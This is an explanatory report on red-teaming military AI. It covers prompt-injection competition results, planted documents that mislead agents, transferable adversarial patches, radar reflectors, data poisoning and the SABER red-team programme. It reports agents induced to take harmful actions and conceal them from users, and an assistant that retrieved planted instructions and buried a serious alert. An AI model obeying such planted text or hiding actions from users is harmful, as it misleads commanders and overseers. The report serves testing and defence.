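A large competition run by the security company Gray Swan provides detailed public evidence on prompt injection against agents. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published by CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, summarises the competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The competition covered 41 scenarios in which an agent used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled part of one item that the agent would read, such as an email, file or web page. To succeed in most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and then hide this from the user in its final reply.

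The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3 percent (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents using software tools (4.8 percent) than against those operating a computer (3.1 percent) or writing code (2.5 percent). More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

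The requirement to hide the attack makes the results more relevant to a headquarters, where a commander may see only an agent's final summary. But the competition also made the attackers' task easier than it would be in war, because participants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Attackers who can respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

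A success rate per attempt can also make a model look safer than it is against a persistent enemy. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5 percent of attempts, yet participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, 200 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and an enemy that planted 200 suspicious documents might be detected. However, an enemy that can practise in private needs to plant only a document that worked in practice runs.

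An adversary with no access to a classified military system may be able to develop attacks against it using a different model. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An adversary could therefore develop its attacks on the most resistant model it can buy. The attacks may work even better if the Pentagon uses a model closely related to a commercial one, though the software around the model could still block them.

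Newer models resist the competition's attacks better. Gray Swan has repeated the event several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn, attacks collected from the competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger automated attacker that adapted to each model. In tests on 100 artificial scenarios, it could reliably make even models that scored well on public tests follow planted instructions. All the models became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, and several leading open-weight models (those anyone can download) resisted poorly.

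These results resemble those from Go, where defences stopped known attacks but not new ones. Kurakin and colleagues point to earlier research in which adaptive attackers raised their success rate against twelve defences from nearly zero to over 90 percent. The team tested Gemini with protections outside the model turned off, so a complete product should resist attacks better. None of these experiments used Maven or Agent Network, so they can't provide a failure rate for either.

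### What military tests assume

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods work for agents in command and control, the military term for directing forces. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and worked out which assumptions about the system under test each practice relies on. They found eight, all of which hold less well for agents.

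| What established tests assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Agents put together new sequences of actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose what to read as they work |
| The connected tools and databases are known before deployment | The set can grow after certification |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Each step affects the next, so small differences build up |
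| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Stored memories alter behaviour without a new software version |
| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Agents interpret each other's free-form messages |
| An operator can understand the system and step in | Agents are opaque, changeable and fast |

An enemy may gain the most by breaking the assumption about inputs. Testers of a radar can list the signals it should receive and check that it rejects values outside the permitted range. But an agent may decide halfway through a task to open a document that the test's designers never considered, and the enemy may have written it. Checking the document's format and length won't show whether it is safe to read. The agent's choices also make test results harder to interpret. If it consults different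 sources in a jamming test than in an ordinary one, testers can't easily tell whether the jamming or the sources changed its answer.

Attacks are easier to miss when an agent behaves differently from run to run. If a planted document misleads an agent in one run out of five, a tester who runs the scenario once has an 80 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and needs 14 independent runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. If the agent remembers earlier runs, the runs are not independent, and 14 may be too few.

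Memory also lets an attack take effect much later. A false report that an agent stores in March might influence a plan in May, when no one remembers the source. The usual rules would not call for a new test, because the software version hasn't changed. Richard and colleagues describe an imaginary naval system that passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next. The picture mixes observations with the system's own inferences, and the officer taking over can't tell which are which. In the quarry example, yesterday's summary became a source in the same way.

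An enemy can also exploit the way agents change priorities. An agent might stop searching a forest because it has responded correctly to new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander, and an observer can't tell which from its behavior alone. An enemy that supplies the intelligence can redirect a correctly working agent whenever it likes.

Testing each agent separately may miss such problems. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. The experiment tested deliberate misuse rather than use in a military headquarters, so its figures don't apply there, but it shows that a system can be unsafe even when each model in it seems safe on its own.

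The review relies on public documents, and classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps. Richard and colleagues also ran no experiments, and inferred the effects on testing from the characteristics of agents. They don't conclude that agents are untestable, and testers may still be able to support narrower claims, such as that software blocks certain actions unless a person has authorised them. Such a block could limit the damage even if an injection manipulated the model.

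### The operator as a target

The Pentagon's main safeguard for both Maven and Agent Network is that people make the decisions. An enemy can try to weaken this safeguard by encouraging operators to trust the system too much, making them stop trusting it, or giving them too much to check.

Over-reliance tends to grow when a system works well. Research reviewed by Richard and colleagues finds that automation usually improves routine performance and reduces workload, but also leaves operators less aware of the situation and slower to recover when it fails. Kane and Chaudhry add that language models produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates, which may encourage people to defer to them. This makes a planted report more persuasive, because the agents rewrite the enemy's claim in the same confident style as the rest of their output.

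Approval rates can't show whether operators are approving a system's suggestions out of habit, because the rates also rise when the system becomes more reliable. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record when operators reject a recommendation and why. Exercise organisers could also include options they know to be false, then measure how many the operators catch and how many good options they wrongly reject.

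An enemy can overload the teams that review targets by increasing the number of plausible targets. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Ten teams sharing the reviews around the clock would have about 14 minutes for each, and doubling the number of targets would cut this to seven. These figures don't estimate the actual review time in Iran, because planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand. But in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, describes the time available to operators as exceedingly small.

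On that first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the death toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense puts it at 175 or more. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. Media reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, not to Iranian deception. AI's role remains unproven. If the reports are right, a false database entry passed every check before the strike, and an entry planted by an enemy might do the same.

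Automation could also give people more time to think. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, the programme behind the system, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If commanders used the time saved to question sources, deception could become harder, but they might use it to strike more targets instead. Stanley said at a conference covered by Breaking Defense that people and machines could also reduce errors by checking each other's work.

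Loss of trust can help an enemy even when its deception fails. Staff who discover several planted reports may start to ignore the system, including its accurate warnings. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to bypass models whose failures nobody has mapped. They criticise a Pentagon requirement to adopt new models within 30 days of release because it leaves little time for that mapping. Kunertova adds that foreign interference is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure in complex systems. A commander who can't tell which has occurred won't know whether to repair the system, change its sources or switch it off.

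Kunertova's finding that people are the most vulnerable element of military AI comes from a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Besides phishing, the study cites cognitive bias and the risk of people losing skills as machines take over their tasks. The project began with desk research and expert interviews. Policy specialists and scholars then challenged the early conclusions at a closed workshop in Washington, and the final step was to develop scenarios of future war. This is a reasonable way to collect informed opinion, but the study didn't experimentally compare attacks on people with attacks on models. The finding therefore supports including operators in tests, but it doesn't justify spending less on protecting the software.

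### When an attack counts as a success

In a conventional penetration test, security specialists try to break into a system and usually demonstrate success by gaining access, stealing data or taking control of a computer. By that standard, the false quarry report achieved nothing. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a wider standard for AI-enabled systems, under which an attack succeeds if an adversary can feasibly induce behaviour, shaped by a learned model, that violates an operational objective. The adversary can do this with or without breaking into a computer.

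Their main example is an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, causing it to downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human analyst. The assistant fails at its job even though no password or server has been compromised.

Under the definition, to count a mistake as an attack, testers must state a threat model, show a feasible route for the adversary, observe the behaviour and identify the objective that it violated. An agent that puts the battery in the wrong place because of a typing error, for example, has failed without being attacked. Because a model may respond differently each time, testers should also report how often the attack works and under what conditions.

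To apply the definition, testers need objectives they can check. "Support good decisions" is too vague, because the developer and the red team could disagree about whether an attack had defeated it. "Never present one source as several" is precise enough, and the agents in the quarry example violated it. If they had told the commander that the claim rested on a single unconfirmed message, and the commander had bombed the quarry anyway, the enemy would still have achieved its aim. But under the definition, it would have deceived the commander without successfully attacking the AI. A test of the whole headquarters should count both kinds of enemy success.

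The choice of standard also affects how to read published success rates. Dziemian and colleagues counted harmful actions that, in most scenarios, the agent also had to conceal. Kurakin and colleagues counted any unrelated action that the attacker had specified, even a harmless one, to measure whether the model followed the wrong instructions. An agent that opened an irrelevant file would fail the second test but might not violate any military objective. The quarry report would not count in either test because it contained no instructions, but it could lead an army to waste its missiles and leave the real battery free to fire.

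## What an attack demands of the adversary

Testers can think of far more attacks than they have time to try. They can choose among them by working out what each would require of a real adversary: knowledge of the model, access to its data or sensors, a way to deliver the effect, good timing, money, and a way to tell whether the attack worked.

| Demand | Smoke | Optimised paint pattern | Backdoor | Planted document |
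|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The system relies on ordinary cameras | The model, or a similar one | Which data the developer will use | A language model will read the document |
| Access | None | None | The training data | A source that the opponent monitors |
| Delivery | Smoke between camera and target | Paint on each vehicle | A trigger on each vehicle | A captured file or intercepted message |
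| Timing | Minutes ahead, in suitable wind | Before the next model update | Before training, perhaps years ahead | Before the commander decides |
| Cost | Low, but paid every time | High to design, low to repeat | Depends on how well the owner guards the data | Low, if a similar model is on sale |
| Sign of success | Fewer accurate strikes | Painted vehicles survive more often | None until the trigger appears | The opponent acts on the document |

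Attackers can find it hard to tell whether an attack worked. Suppose drones hit 30 percent of plain trucks, and a new paint scheme would cut this to 20 percent. An army would have to follow about 290 trucks of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck by the usual statistical standard. By then the opponent may have updated the drones. Kunertova describes a similar problem with cyberattacks, whose effects are difficult to assess in real time and which require prior intelligence about the right datasets and processing centres.

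Owners can make an attack harder still by hiding the system's responses. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam filter, which combines several layers of checks and does not respond instantly. A spammer therefore learns little about which layer caught a message.

Cost has two parts, the price of designing an attack and the price of each use. Suppose an optimised pattern costs $2 million to design and $50 to paint on a vehicle, while enough smoke to hide a vehicle costs $500. If n vehicles use the pattern before the opponent changes its model, the cost per vehicle in dollars is:

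2,000,000 ÷ n + 50

If both methods work equally well, the pattern is cheaper only when more than about 4,400 vehicles use it. Designed attacks therefore make the most sense against a model that a large force uses unchanged for a long time.

Researchers rarely do this kind of accounting. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three gave a cost in money. Papers on attacks counted queries instead, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

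### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and all its parameters, and can calculate which changes to an input would do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. These labels are loose, because some black-box attackers can query the model as often as they like, while others cannot query it at all and have to practise on a substitute. A test report should therefore list exactly what the attackers had.

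In a 2022 study for RAND, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and it labelled 73 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly. They then altered the pictures' pixels to attack the classifier, using five levels of knowledge. Attackers without an exact copy of the classifier built a substitute model and designed the attack on that.

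| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Withholding information from the attacker preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. Even the least informed attacker reduced the classifier's accuracy to little more than the 10 percent expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary between models, and they suspect that a good substitute model was easy to build because CIFAR-10 is so uniform. Blurring the substitute's training pictures, to imitate an enemy with different cameras, raised the accuracy under attack only to 20 percent.

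They still recommend protecting parameters and training data, because an attacker without them has to collect and label pictures. That would often be a burden, but an army trying to hide its own tanks has plenty to photograph.

Two defences had serious drawbacks. One was to divide the training data among three models and keep two in reserve in case an enemy stole the first. Each model was trained on less data and was therefore weaker, scoring 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack instead of 18. The other was to scramble the pixels in a secret way before the model processed them. This made attacks much less effective but reduced normal accuracy by 20 percent.

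### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attack designed on one model (the substitute) transfers if it also fools another (the target). The weighted-sum detector from the discussion of adversarial examples shows how this can happen. The attacker nudges each pixel in the direction that lowers the substitute's score. The nudge also lowers the target's score if the target's weight for that pixel has the same sign as the substitute's, and raises it if the signs are opposite.

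Suppose all the weights are the same size and the two models agree on the sign for a share p of the pixels. The attack then keeps this fraction of its full effect on the target:

2p − 1

The attack keeps 60 percent of its effect with agreement on 80 percent of pixels, and has no effect with agreement on half of them, the level expected by chance.

Models tend to agree more often than they would by chance because they learn from similar data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the transfer of attacks between models to brittle features, which are patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change can reverse. The researchers trained various architectures on data in which only brittle features were useful. Attacks transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from this data.

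An attack built against one model may not work on another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a task on which attacks did not transfer between a linear model and a quadratic one, although both were easy to fool. Testers therefore can't assume that a secret model is safe or that a published attack will work on it. They can give a red team a plausible substitute for the model and measure how many of the team's attacks work on the real system.

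### RAND's trials with cameras, radar and speech

The CIFAR-10 attackers could edit every pixel, which a battlefield enemy normally can't do. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined American forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted speech. AI would sift the data, and people would check what it flagged. The enemy had to stay hidden by physical means. The researchers excluded attacks through computer networks, partly because an intruder who could alter the images could also do more destructive things. They left decoys for future work.

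For the camera trial, the researchers drove a Jeep through desert and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 metres). They designed printed patches to fool three detectors, with full knowledge of each. When they added the patches to images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patches worked at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the patterns. They estimated that at realistic distances an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that rarely move.

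Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success from about 40 and 60 metres. A printed 1.2 by 0.8 metre patch on a car's roof cut an older detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level. Their results also confirm that digital success is a poor guide to success outdoors, because strips around the car worked best digitally but the roof patch worked best outdoors. Like the RAND team, they assumed the attacker had a complete copy of the detector.

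With the same camera at 25,000 feet (7,600 metres), the roof patch would have to be about 150 metres long to look as large as it did from 60 metres. This is close to RAND's estimate. But a surveillance aircraft would normally carry a longer lens, and a lens that shows the car clearly might show the patch clearly too. The number of pixels covering the vehicle is therefore a better guide than altitude alone.

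For radar, Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that bounce radar pulses back and show up as bright spots. Placing a one-foot reflector on each vehicle lowered a detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100, while scattering reflectors at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on vehicles with reflectors brought the score back to 56. The researchers judged reflectors a poor way to hide, since bright spots also attract attention. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a more sophisticated arrangement of four reflectors that fooled a radar classifier 69.1 percent of the time across changing viewing angles. This makes reflectors look more promising than they did in 2022, but the attack has only been simulated and requires full knowledge of the classifier.

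The speech trial compared a mathematically designed attack with crude changes to recordings of Mandarin speakers.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Designed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate, the number of sound measurements per second, did by far the most damage. A cut of just 10 percent significantly reduced accuracy without listeners noticing. But the comparison is unfair to the designed attack, whose inventors built it to fool transcription software, not speaker-recognition software. It could fool transcription software every time, but only when the attacker fed the file directly to the software. It failed when played into a microphone and sent by radio. Zhang and colleagues also cite a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needed only queries and fooled speaker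 recognition over the air in 70 to 100 percent of laboratory tests.

### Combining several sensors

A printed patch won't fool a radar, so Zhang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of sensor. The benefit depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose three independent sensors each detect a target 80 percent of the time and raise a false alarm in 5 percent of empty scenes. If one sensor is enough to trigger an alert, the system detects 99.2 percent of targets but raises a false alarm in about 14.3 percent of empty scenes. If at least two sensors must agree, it detects 89.6 percent of targets and raises a false alarm in about 0.7 percent of empty scenes.

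| Rule for reporting a target | Targets found | Targets found if the enemy defeats one sensor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Any one of three sensors | 99% | 96% | 14% |
| At least two of three sensors | 90% | 64% | 0.7% |

A majority vote among sensors almost eliminates false alarms, but an enemy who defeats one sensor can make the whole system perform worse than a single sensor normally does. Accepting a report from any sensor makes hiding much harder, but it makes decoys more effective because the enemy has to fool only one sensor.

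Sensors may also fail together. Zhang and colleagues examine a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road. Two of the vehicle's three sensor systems failed to detect the pedestrian correctly. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times and discarded its record of earlier movement each time, so it couldn't predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a simple vote among sensors may not be enough, and that a system should keep tracking an object even when it is unsure what the object is.

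In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), Wei, Huang and colleagues designed a single patch to fool both visible-light and infrared detectors, with a success rate of over 80 percent. This contradicts RAND's 2022 statement that such attacks were limited to one type of sensor. The paper doesn't show that a patch can also defeat radar.

### The case that designed attacks matter little

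Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more practical methods are often available. Fooling a particular model is only one way for a commander to get a convoy through. Smoke requires no copy of the model, still works after the next software update, and also blocks the view of any person watching the video. Jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, and decoys can use up the defender's missiles, so an adversary with these options may never need the mathematical expertise to attack a model.

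Civilian experience supports this argument. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks that phishers have known for decades. Apruzzese and colleagues say practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against designed attacks.

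Sceptics also object to how researchers set up their experiments. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to software that detects network intrusions. A real intruder can't see the deployed model's parameters and normally can't query it, and many changes that would fool the model are impossible in real network traffic. Elaborate defences against such attacks may therefore not be worth the effort.

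Kunertova similarly concludes that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability. If she is right, armed forces could get most of the protection they need from good cyber security and electronic warfare. She adds that the consequences may still differ, because commanders who depend on AI lose more when it fails.

### Why the sceptics' evidence still calls for testing

The sceptics are probably right that most attackers will try smoke, static and decoys first. These also exploit the system, so a test of exploitability should include them. In RAND's speech trial, a red team that tried only the designed attack would have reported that accuracy fell to 70 percent, and would have missed the easier change that cut it to 32 percent.

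Attackers can find a good change by trial and error instead of calculating the best one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, sees how the detector responds and keeps the best result. This takes more attempts than calculating the change, but the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's parameters.

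The lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at phishing pages that had made the detector uncertain, but a fully successful attack would make it confidently wrong, so it wouldn't appear in that sample. They acknowledge that they can't yet prove real attackers avoid these methods. Military attacks are even less likely to become public. If an enemy carried out 20 successful attacks, and each had a 5 percent chance of being noticed and reported, there would be a 36 percent chance that none would be reported. Few people have looked systematically, and according to DARPA's *SABER*, the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

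An enemy who captures or steals a model also avoids many of the demands that make designed attacks impractical. In RAND's CIFAR-10 experiment, an exact copy was only slightly more useful than a substitute. But with a copy, the enemy might not have to count hundreds of destroyed trucks to learn whether a pattern works. The experts Kunertova consulted listed espionage at suppliers' laboratories among the most likely actions against military AI.

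### Whether AI makes attacks cheaper

AI agents can now do some of the work of designing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents invented attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on language models. *AttackPilot* (2025) describes an agent that tries to extract private information from machine-learning services without human help and can adapt to defences such as query limits.

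*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents will change which systems are worth attacking. Attackers have tended to ignore niche or custom systems because each one takes so much manual work. An agent can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so it can be worth using even if it fails on most of them. Many military systems are custom-built, so their obscurity may protect them less than it used to.

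In the paint example, if AI cut the design cost from $2 million to $200,000, the pattern would become cheaper than smoke after about 440 vehicles instead of 4,400. But the evidence so far concerns software and language models, not camouflage. Even with an AI agent, the adversary would still have to paint the vehicles or get a false document to the right reader at the right time.

### Chinese and Russian work on countering AI

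China's armed forces treat an opponent's AI as a target, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). Their newspaper, PLA Daily, has described "counter-AI warfare" as simultaneous attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. Attacks on data include false signals and coatings that make one vehicle resemble another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs crafted to exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power range from striking data centres to flooding the battlefield with electromagnetic noise, which ties up the opponent's limited computing power. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists backdoors and adversarial attacks, so at least some of them take these methods seriously.

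The exercise that Defense One describes relied on older methods. At the Zhurihe training ground, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and exposed its own positions. It had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise. The account doesn't separate the AI's mistakes from those of its operators, and an army has reasons to publicise its successes. Still, the exercise shows that Chinese units practise against AI-assisted targeting.

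Chinese companies sell products for both approaches. JX Gauss offers full-size inflatable decoys, with moving parts, of radar vehicles, and RealAI's software automatically generates inputs designed to fool a model. RealAI markets its software for defence, but an attacker could use similar software to look for weaknesses. Chinese planners also expect adversaries to use deception. PLA Daily has called for exercises in which commanders practise spotting and overruling bad advice from their own AI.

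Public evidence about Russia concerns field practice more than research. Russia has put tyres on its bombers and stripes on its trucks. Both measures are cheap, and its forces could try them without a copy of any Ukrainian model. According to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to have "a brief shelf life", but repainting a truck costs much less than designing an optimised pattern.

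## How a red team tests a whole system

A driverless supply truck needs a learned model to recognise obstacles, as well as cameras, a planner to choose its path, brakes and perhaps a soldier who can take over. An enemy who wants to stop the supplies could attack any of these. A red team that attacks only the model will miss some ways of stopping the truck, and may report weaknesses that don't affect whether the supplies arrive.

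### How later stages absorb or amplify an error

Suppose the truck drives one kilometre in 100 seconds and its detector examines ten camera frames a second. To avoid braking for isolated errors, the planner stops the truck only when the detector reports an obstacle in at least three of the last five frames. On one trip, the detector reports false obstacles in 20 of the 1,000 frames. If those frames are distributed at random, the chance that they stop the truck even once is only about 4 percent, so the planner filters out nearly all of the errors.

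An attacker who interfered with the sensor could produce the same 20 false reports in five bursts of four, and each burst would stop the truck. If each stop lasted 20 seconds, the trip would take twice as long, even though the detector made no more mistakes than before.

Testing the model alone can also make an attack look more serious than it is. A pattern might make the detector mistake a parked lorry for a bus every time. The attack would have a perfect success rate in a test of the model, but the truck using the detector would steer around either vehicle.

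Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that a system can be insecure even when each of its components is secure, and that suitable controls can make a system secure even when its components aren't. They base this on established engineering principles and don't measure how often either happens with AI.

### How AI red teaming came to focus on models

Red teaming was originally broader than a search for software flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Department of Defense set up formal red teams to challenge its own assumptions.

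Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models, mostly generative ones such as chatbots. They think a red team should start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether the job needs AI and how an adversary might exploit the system.

Published research supports their complaint. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or breaking into its ordinary software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Military red teams seldom publish, so these papers may not fully reflect what they do.

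Some specialists would rather keep AI red teaming separate from cyber security, which might impose the wrong structure on a technology that is changing quickly. Majumdar and colleagues also concede that cyber security methods may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour is less predictable. But if an enemy can attack a truck through a network, a radio signal or a painted board, using separate teams would mean that nobody tests these attacks in combination.

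### SABER's premise

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the most ambitious public attempt to build a combined team. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes its manager, the Army officer Nathaniel Bastian, complaining that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the links between them.

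Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors in the presentation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that operational AI red teaming did not exist. The Pentagon, Bastian said, had no adequate tools or procedures for it, no testing ground, and no proper guidelines for certifying the teams.

This was a pitch for a new programme, and DARPA elsewhere refers more cautiously to "a limited ability" to assess deployed systems. Smith and colleagues had already published their red-team method in 2023, and *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* mentions GARD, another DARPA programme, which develops ways to evaluate attacks on vision and autonomy models. But neither is a regular programme of combined attacks on military systems in the field, so the premise seems to describe public work fairly.

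DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories. The programme's solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks might achieve. That makes sense for a single attack, which will usually lose some of its effect in the field, but a combination of attacks could do more damage than any of them did alone in the laboratory.

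SABER combines four kinds of method, which DARPA abbreviates to PACE:

- physical changes to the scene, such as printed patterns
- adversarial AI, meaning inputs designed to exploit a model
- cyber intrusion
- electronic warfare, such as interference with sensors

A team might break into a computer to copy the truck's model, use the copy to design a pattern, and then put the pattern beside the road. DARPA calls such a sequence an "AI kill chain". It hypothesizes that a red team equipped to build these sequences will assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team that isn't.

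### Setting the objective and the threat model

The testers start with what the system has to accomplish. For the supply truck, they might require it to reach a unit ten kilometres away within 40 minutes on at least nine out of ten trips. Majumdar and colleagues would also have them state what the system must never do, such as drive into a crowd.

Planners can do some of this before a truck exists. In a cyber tabletop exercise, they identify the functions the mission depends on and the cyber risks to each. *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026), from the US Department of War, warns that finding vulnerabilities late leads to expensive redesigns, vulnerable systems in the field, or both.

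The team then defines the threat model. It might assume an enemy infantry company with jammers, lasers and a captured earlier version of the truck, but no agent inside the manufacturer. Sinha and colleagues recommend basing such profiles on current intelligence and keeping to them closely. Otherwise a team may drift towards the attacks its members find most interesting.

The red team and the system's owner also agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope of the test, what actions are off limits and how to handle the results. On a military range, the rules might forbid jamming that could reach civilian aircraft, or lasers that could injure someone's eyes.

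### Mapping the points of entry

The team then lists the places where an enemy could interfere with the system. Bastian's presentation marks eight, from the scene where sensors gather training data to the one where the finished model operates. The table applies them to the supply truck.

| Point of entry | What an attacker could do | What might happen to the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Scene during data collection | Arrange objects so that they corrupt later training | It learns to treat a certain kind of roadblock as harmless |
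| Sensors | Interfere with them directly | Its lidar registers a wall that isn't there |
| Link from sensors to stored data | Corrupt recordings on the way | Developers train on damaged pictures |
| Training database | Break in and alter examples | It fails on one type of road |
| Model | Change the parameters | It ignores a chosen object |
| Live feed to the running model | Degrade the input | It reacts to obstacles too late |
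| Running model's responses | Probe them to learn about the model or its training data | The enemy learns what makes it brake |
| Scene during use | Display a backdoor trigger or adversarial pattern | It misreads the road ahead |

A field test can't cover all of these equally well. DARPA's solicitation gives the example of an intruder who poisons training data so that a model performs badly in one environment but well on test ranges. The red team would not see that failure on the range, however hard it attacked the truck, so it also has to inspect the database or test the truck somewhere that resembles where the army will use it.

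Poisoning is difficult to stage realistically because the attack works only if the developers retrain on the poisoned data. In DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a prospective contractor asked whether SABER's defenders would be sure to retrain. DARPA promised to test poisoned data pipelines but did not guarantee retraining. A real attacker would face the same uncertainty.

### Cooperative tests, then an adversarial one

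In a cooperative test, the developers give the red team designs and accounts and answer its questions. According to the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2014), the cooperative stage of its cyber tests is meant to describe the system's security in a fully operational setting and, where necessary, to take the place of an enemy's reconnaissance. An enemy might study the truck for two years, and testers who have only a few weeks can partly make up for this by reading the manual.

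The red team can also use simulation at this stage. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* describes software that automatically searches for conditions in which a system fails, such as poor satellite navigation. Finding these failures in simulation costs far less than in the field, and the team can save its field time for the most promising attacks.

In an adversarial test, the red team works without the developers' help. It attacks while the system carries out its mission, preferably with ordinary soldiers operating it who don't know what is coming. Unlike a cooperative test, this can show whether attackers could get in unaided, and whether the crew would notice them and recover.

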